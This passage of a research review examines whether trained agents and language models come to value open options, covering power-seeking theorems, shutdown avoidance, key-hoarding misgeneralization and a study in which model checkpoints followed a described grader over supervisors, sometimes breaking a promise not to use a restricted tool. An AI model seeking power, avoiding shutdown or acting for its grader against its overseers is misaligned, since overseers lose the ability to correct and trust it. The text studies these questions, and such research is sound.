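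Researchers now use empowerment mainly to make agents explore or learn skills before they have a particular task. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) adapts methods for learning varied skills so that they maximize empowerment in large, open-ended settings, and *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behavior. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also uses it to encourage exploration, but warns that an agent with a faulty model of its world may favor states where its actions make the outcome less certain. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer chooses which parts of the future count, so an agent could, for example, value control over only its own position.

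There is a little evidence that people respond to empowerment too. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. They also performed better when empowerment was high, so the frustration may have come from doing badly rather than from lacking options.

### Options on the way to most goals

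Empowerment as usually defined counts only where the agent can be after a fixed number of steps. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that this can miss choices that matter. Suppose a traveler can have lunch in either of two towns and spend the night in either of two others. On one map, each lunch town has a single road, leading to a different night town. On another, roads connect each lunch town to both night towns. Her empowerment is 1 bit on either map, whether measured at lunch or at night, yet the second map allows four itineraries and the first only two. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) addresses this by measuring influence over the whole path. It applies the measure to people, so a robot's behavior is rated by how much empowerment it leaves a human.

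Turner and colleagues instead define an agent's power as how well it could do from now on, averaged over many goals it might have. The table compares this with empowerment for an agent that can settle in one of several final states. The third column assumes the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, so it follows the same rule as the best of several keys for a pigeon. The last column assumes the agent knows that all the states are equally good.

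| Final states within reach | Empowerment | Power with random rewards | Reward if every state pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Turner and colleagues then proved a theorem about optimal policies, the best possible behavior for a given reward function. Suppose one action leads to a region where the agent can do everything it could do after a second action, apart from a relabeling of the states, and perhaps more. If the agent can reach each region only by taking the action that leads there, the first action is optimal for most reward functions.

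"Most" here means most of the possible ways to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states, whichever reward function one starts with. Suppose going left leads to one final state, going right leads to a choice of three, and the four states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order. The 10 is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible orders, so going right is optimal three times as often as going left. Any four different rewards would give the same count.

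Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying active gives access to many others. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, one of their examples, staying alive tends to be optimal even when arbitrary rewards replace the game's score, because a dead player can reach only one final screen.

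None of the agents in this count values options for their own sake. In the 18 cases, the agent goes right because the 10 is there. It would do just as well on a path that led only to the 10, so it would give up no reward to keep the other two states available. In the remaining six cases, it goes straight to the dead end. Only an observer who doesn't know where the 10 is has reason to predict that the agent will choose the side with more options. The theorem therefore concerns instrumental value, and it gives no reason by itself to expect that training will make an agent value options for their own sake. Offered one feeding place or two identical ones, an optimal agent rewarded only for food would be indifferent, and it would give up no food to have the second.

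Even the instrumental tendency has exceptions, some of which Turner and colleagues point out. In one of their environments, one move leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67. The second move is nevertheless optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour. Options that an agent can't find are also useless to it. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one side has two final states that are easy to reach and the other has three, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. A learner that has discovered neither action has two usable options on the first side and only one on the second. They also stress that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

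### How far the theorem reaches

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would probably do if its desires were drawn at random. In one example, the agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, the chance that it most wants the first is one in ten, so it will probably wait. Gallow therefore agrees that an agent with random desires tends to favor choices that leave it more choices later.

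But an agent can favor having more choices later without favoring survival or resources. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing may lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or power. He adds that having more options can have drawbacks, such as the effort of deliberating or the resentment of others who have fewer.

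Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether counting reward functions can predict behavior at all. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Either designers can make agents harmless this way, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states inside and outside Dreamland is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

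Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent from shuffled versions of its goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 didn't avoid the reverse values by luck, and giving him more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one. This seems a sound objection to treating all the shuffles as equally probable. Turner and colleagues accept that some may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards. The theorem's mathematics is not in dispute, but predicting how a trained agent will behave also requires evidence about which goals training produces.

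*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a qualified defense of the view that power is useful for most goals. It concedes that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they bring, so the usefulness of power has little predictive value. It has more if agents will have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This argument, too, is about power as a means to an agent's goals.

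### Keys without chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network agent that did develop a habit of gathering more than it could use. The agent moved through computer-generated mazes containing keys and chests. It picked up any key it came across, and reaching a chest with a key opened the chest and used up the key. Only opening a chest brought a reward.

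The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. These detours could only lower its score under the training objective, which discounted rewards slightly for each step of delay. At the rate Langosco and colleagues used, 50 extra steps would reduce a chest's value by about 5%.

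Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests occasionally. This worked well in training, and picking up keys may have been easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests. Collecting keys thus became a learned proxy for reward. They describe the hoarding but don't count the surplus keys. The agent earned much less in the test mazes than in training, but part of that gap could reflect a difference in how many chests could be opened.

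The agent behaved like the people in the door game, who spent clicks on rooms they were unlikely to use. Both kept pursuing something that is often worth having when it was no longer worth the effort. But the keys were not about to disappear, so aversion to option loss cannot explain why the agent fetched them. Unlike the players, who could read the instructions and learn as they played, the agent met the test mazes only after its training had ended, so its persistence is not evidence that it valued keys intrinsically. A better test would resume training in mazes with too many keys and measure how quickly the habit faded.

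The agent seems to have been drawn to anything that looked like a key, rather than to having spare keys. The screen displayed the keys it already held in the top right corner, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. An agent that valued having keys in reserve would have had no reason to pursue ones it already had.

A related experiment shows how hard it is to say what such an agent values. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent on CoinRun, a game where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. When they then made the wall passable, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the part that chooses actions took the agent through the wall all 114 times it got there. The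 two parts had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for keys.

### Repeats and a partial remedy

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, repeated the experiment in simpler mazes. Most of the training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but some had 10 keys and 3 chests, like the test mazes. With ordinary training, the agents still collected more keys than they needed unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were of the second kind.

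A bad habit barely lowers an agent's average reward if the situations that expose it are rare. Suppose 1% of training mazes have surplus keys, and an agent that hoards them loses half of its reward there. Its average reward falls by only about 0.5%, which training may never correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can still pass as nearly optimal if the share of mazes that expose this behavior is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of perfection.

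The number of revealing cases needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated that experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Designers often don't know in advance which cases will reveal a problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested training methods in which a second program searches for mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning that it gets much less reward than it could. If the agent hoards keys, mazes with more keys than it needs should produce high regret, so the program should select more of them until the agent stops hoarding. They proved that an agent that comes close to minimizing its worst-case regret cannot lose much reward by hoarding,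 provided that the program can find or create such mazes and that the reward in them is correct.

In practice, the results depended on how accurately the program measured regret. When it calculated the best possible score for each maze exactly, the most flexible version prevented the problem even when only one training maze in 100,000 was revealing. When it had to estimate that score from the highest one the agent had achieved, the same version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. In a maze with ten keys but only three chests, an agent seldom gets a high score by luck. The estimate is then too low, so the agent seems to have little room for improvement, and the program skips the mazes that would correct the agent.

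Thorstad argues that hoarding of this kind depends on the agent being very simple. A system trained on text about nearly everything people know is less likely to make the mistake, and any current language model can explain why collecting keys while ignoring chests would be wrong. Broader training should help, since it includes more cases in which the proxy fails. But a model's ability to explain the mistake is weak evidence that it would avoid it. In the door experiments, even players who had read that all the rooms paid the same on average switched more when doors could disappear. To find out whether a language model gives up too much to keep options open, researchers have to give it options it can keep only by sacrificing something, and record what it sacrifices.

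## Whether trained language models value open options

A language model could come to give up too much to keep options open in two ways. Its developers first train it to predict text, mostly written by people, so it may copy their habits. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks, so it may keep options open because doing so has led to reward. These explanations differ on when the behavior should appear and what should trigger it.

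The experiments on people and animals are a reason to test models, but they are a poor basis for predicting the results. The preference for choosing varied widely between individuals and between methods of measuring it, and some people would have paid to avoid choosing.

### Habits copied from people

People write a lot of advice about keeping options open and about committing to one thing. A model trained to continue text learns which attitude suits which passage, so it need not have a single attitude of its own. If it imitated Freundt's participants perfectly, it would pay to choose in some conversations and pay to avoid choosing in others. On average it would pay a positive premium to choose, but that average would describe the participants better than the model.

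People's writing also differs from their behavior. Hardly anyone playing a game like the door game writes down each click, but many people have written about the experiment's lesson. A model may therefore copy people's stated views about options more closely than their habits.

A model may also recognize the experiment. If it is given three shrinking doors, colored red, blue and green, it could recall that the best strategy is to stay in one room. An experimenter can check for this by keeping the payoffs and changing the story, for example to warehouse leases that expire unless the tenant visits. If the model plays well with doors but wastes money on leases, it was probably recalling what it had learned about the door experiment.

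A habit copied from people should also depend on whom the model is imitating. If a model has absorbed the difference Bonney and colleagues found between salespeople and other people, it should give up more to keep an option open when its instructions tell it to act as a sales representative. There is less reason to expect a habit learned from reward in software tasks to vary with the role.

The two routes differ most clearly in timing. A copied habit should be present before reinforcement learning starts, while a habit learned from reward should grow during it. Developers could check this by giving the same test to each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at intervals during training. The two routes can also combine, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes produces, and much of what it tries first comes from imitation.

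### Reward for keeping options

Agents that use computers often benefit from having options. An agent that saves a backup before editing a file can undo a mistake, and one that asks for access to a whole folder won't have to stop and ask again. The theorem that Turner and colleagues proved doesn't say what training will make an agent want. Alex Turner, the theorem's lead author, took up that question in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024), an essay whose argument runs roughly as follows:

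1. Training strengthens whatever behavior reliably completes tasks.
2. Many tasks involve gaining power, so the AI completes them by seeking power.
3. Training therefore reinforces power-seeking actions over and over.
4. There is a decent chance that the parts of the network strengthened in this way will favor gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

An agent that gains power in Turner's sense usually gains options, so the argument should also apply to small cases, such as keeping a spare tool.

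Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. A commenter on Turner's essay objects that the behavior still looks instrumental. An AI might seek too much power because seeking power has so often worked. This learned proxy would explain why the AI gives up more for power than the power is worth, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. The difference matters in practice because a habit tied to familiar situations is easier to predict, and perhaps to remove, than a general desire for power.

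Rewarded behavior is also compatible with many motives. An agent may ask for access to a whole folder because it likes having access, because it wants to finish the user's work, or because it expects whoever grades the work to approve, and it gets the same reward in each case. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motives less than its actions, so developers might preserve good values in a model even while they reward it for seeking power. If so, the fourth step isn't inevitable. But for the same reason, good behavior during training doesn't rule out a bad motive, and Turner claims only a decent chance of preserving good values.

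Training may be slow to correct a habit that often lowers reward, if it lowers it only slightly each time. Suppose keeping a spare tool adds 0.05 to the reward in 60% of training tasks and subtracts 0.01 in the other 40%. An agent that always keeps the tool gains 0.026 on average, and one that keeps it only where it helps gains 0.030. Learning when to drop the tool therefore adds only 0.004, so training encourages it much less strongly than keeping the tool in the first place. An agent trained this way could carry useless tools for a long time without valuing them intrinsically.

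### Why varied training might favor general habits

Developers now train models on many kinds of tasks, which may affect which habits the models keep. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

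Training in many environments gives more practice to strategies that carry over between them than to skills specific to one. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a skill specific to that environment gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each specific skill gets only ten rounds, but a strategy that carries over fully still gets 1,000.

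An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, works through a toy model of the same question. It sorts each attempt by whether the model reasons about how to get reward. If p is the probability that it does, then

average reward = p × (reward with such reasoning) + (1 − p) × (reward without it)

Suppose attempts with this reasoning succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. If training adjusts the odds of such reasoning to raise the average success rate, the size of the adjustment is proportional to p × (1 − p) × 0.2, where p is the share of attempts that use the reasoning. The adjustment is about 25 times smaller at a p of 0.01 than at a p of 0.5, so a rare way of thinking spreads slowly at first, even if it works better. Meanwhile, the model also gets better at each task without this reasoning. If those attempts also reach a 60% success rate, the reasoning no longer has an advantage and training stops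 making it more common.

Under the post's assumptions, adding environments helps reward-seeking prevail over ordinary skills, provided that reward-seeking transfers well between environments and ordinary skills don't. The less often a model reasons about reward at the start, the more environments this takes. The post describes some of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds, and proposes testing them on small language models before relying on them.

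*Physics of RL* notes in a footnote that much of its discussion could equally describe other patterns that help in a large enough part of training, such as seeking power as a means to other goals. Keeping spare options might be one of these patterns, but it is a weaker candidate than seeking reward, which helps in any training task where the model can work out what brings reward. Spare options help in some tasks and hinder in others, so more varied training also adds tasks that discourage keeping them, as mazes with surplus keys did for Abdel Sadek's agents.

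As an agent improves, it should get less reward for keeping spare tools, because it can better tell in advance which tool it will need. Sorg's worm-hunting agents fit this idea, since an extra reward for variety did not help those that could already plan far enough ahead.

A commenter on the post adds that arithmetic also carries over to many environments, yet nobody would call it a motive. Similarly, a model might learn to judge when a backup is worth having, a useful general skill, without coming to want backups. Evidence that a pattern carries over to many environments is therefore not enough to show that the model values it.

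### Working for the grader

A model may also keep an option because it expects approval for doing so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied this kind of motive in checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader, the person or program that scores its work, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a late checkpoint had to give a random odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

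Simply telling a model what the grader wants is an unreliable test, because models can be suspicious of claims in their prompts. Højmark and colleagues instead trained copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated a claim about the grader as fact. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain way of writing code while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

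grader gap = how often the first copy uses that style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed neither party would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the other party would have a negative gap. Reading about the style could make a model use it more, but both copies read about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel out.

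The gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. It stayed small when the documents set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. What the model thought the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

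Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they already partly knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap for one coding style averaged 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to flatter.

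These results show that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to while it still does its tasks well, which is one part of Turner's argument, but they don't show that the models valued options. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some further purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models had come to value a means as an end. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several related motives at least as plausible, so a large gap would not show exactly what the model wanted either.

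For research on options, the finding mainly adds a rival explanation. A model that pays to keep a useless tool may be guessing that its grader likes caution. Researchers could test this with the same method. One copy of the model would read that graders reward keeping spare tools while developers want agents to be economical, and the other would read the opposite. If the first copy paid for the tool in 70% of attempts and the second in 20%, beliefs about the grader would account for much of the behavior.

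### How models differ from pigeons and people

A hungry pigeon loses something when it gives up food, but it is less clear what a language model loses when it spends imaginary credits. If nothing in the model's training or instructions makes credits matter, its willingness to spend them to keep options open is weak evidence that it values those options. A useful test has to make the model give up something that matters, such as some of its chance of completing a task it was trained to complete.

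A model with a fixed task also lacks the changing appetites that give an animal a reason to want variety. But it may not be able to predict what the user will ask for next, which is an ordinary reason to keep tools available.

Language models also differ from animals in how they learn. An animal keeps learning throughout an experiment, so researchers can watch a learned preference fade. Most language models don't change their weights, the numbers set by training, while people use them. A model can adjust to what it has read in the current conversation, but without memory it carries nothing into the next one. If it gives something up to keep an option open in a thousand separate conversations, that doesn't show that the preference survives experience, because the model couldn't learn from the earlier attempts.

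Resuming training would not fully solve this. Singh's simulated agents had a built-in reward function that experience could not change, but further training can alter anything in a language model's weights, including whatever makes it value options, if it values them. A preference that disappears with retraining could have been either a habit or an intrinsic value, so persistence, the best way to tell the two apart in people and animals, is weaker evidence in language models.

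In other respects, models are easier to study than animals. An experimenter can give one copy of a model a free choice and an identical copy a forced one, which is a closer comparison than any yoked control for monkeys. But a thousand runs of one model, like a thousand sessions with one bird, give a precise measurement of that individual and little information about others, so the experimenter also needs to test models from separate training runs.

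Experiments in which models resist shutdown do not help much with this question, because a model also has to keep running to finish its task.

### A test with a useless tool

Suppose an agent has a task to complete and 100 credits, and each credit left at the end raises its score. It already has the tool it needs. A second tool will disappear unless the agent pays a fee, but the agent is truthfully told in its instructions that this tool cannot help with the rest of the task. Given that information, the second tool has no option value, and paying to keep it wastes credits.

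However, the agent may not believe the instructions. Suppose the second tool could save at most 30 credits. Paying 1 credit would make sense if the agent thought the tool had more than a 1 in 30 chance of saving that much. Paying 15 would make sense only if it thought the chance was more than one half. Paying 31 would never make sense, provided that the agent accepts the 30-credit limit. The experiment should therefore include fees above and below 30 credits, and let the agent try the tool beforehand so that it doesn't have to rely on the instructions.

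In some trials, the tool should be useful. If it has a 20% chance of saving 30 credits, its option value is 6 credits. An agent that pays 5 credits for the tool in these trials, but nothing when it is useless, is calculating well. An agent that pays 5 credits in both cases isn't responding to usefulness. Other trials should charge a fee to remove the tool. An agent that pays both to keep the tool and to remove it may just be accepting whatever it is offered, like the gym members who accepted opposite contracts.

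The experimenter would then vary the name of the tool and the kind of task, since both can be expected to matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that conspicuous features drove how the agents' behavior carried over. An agent that has often benefited from things called "backup" may therefore respond to the word. The three reasons for giving something up to keep an option open predict different results.

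| Condition | Calculation | Learned proxy | Intrinsic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent understands that the tool is useless | Doesn't pay | Pays if the situation resembles training | Pays |
| The fee exceeds the most the tool could save | Doesn't pay | May pay, if spare tools cost little in training | Pays only if it values the option that much |
| "Backup" becomes "module 7" | No change | Pays less | No change |
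| The task moves from software to travel booking | No change | Pays less | No change |
| The agent can restore a lost tool for free | Doesn't pay | May pay if the warning is familiar | Has no reason to pay |

The last condition is adapted from the fourth door experiment. An agent that gives something up to keep the tool in this condition is probably reacting to its disappearance, or doubting that it will return. The agent's own explanation would be weak evidence either way, since Højmark and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it finally does.

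A broad enough proxy would pass most of these checks. If an agent pays to keep options open under every label and in every kind of task, while correctly predicting that it will lose credits, its habit covers options in general. The disagreement between Turner and the commenter is then partly about words. The test can still settle how far the behavior extends and how much reward the agent will knowingly give up.

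To find where the behavior came from, an experimenter would need to control the training. They could start with two copies of one model and train both on similar tasks, with spare tools often useful for one copy and never useful for the other. Both would then take the test with the useless tool. If only the first copy gave something up to keep the tool, reward during training would be the likely cause. If both copies and the original model gave up the same amount, the habit probably came from human text. A similar experiment would settle whether pigeons learn to like a second key, but it would require raising them from hatching.
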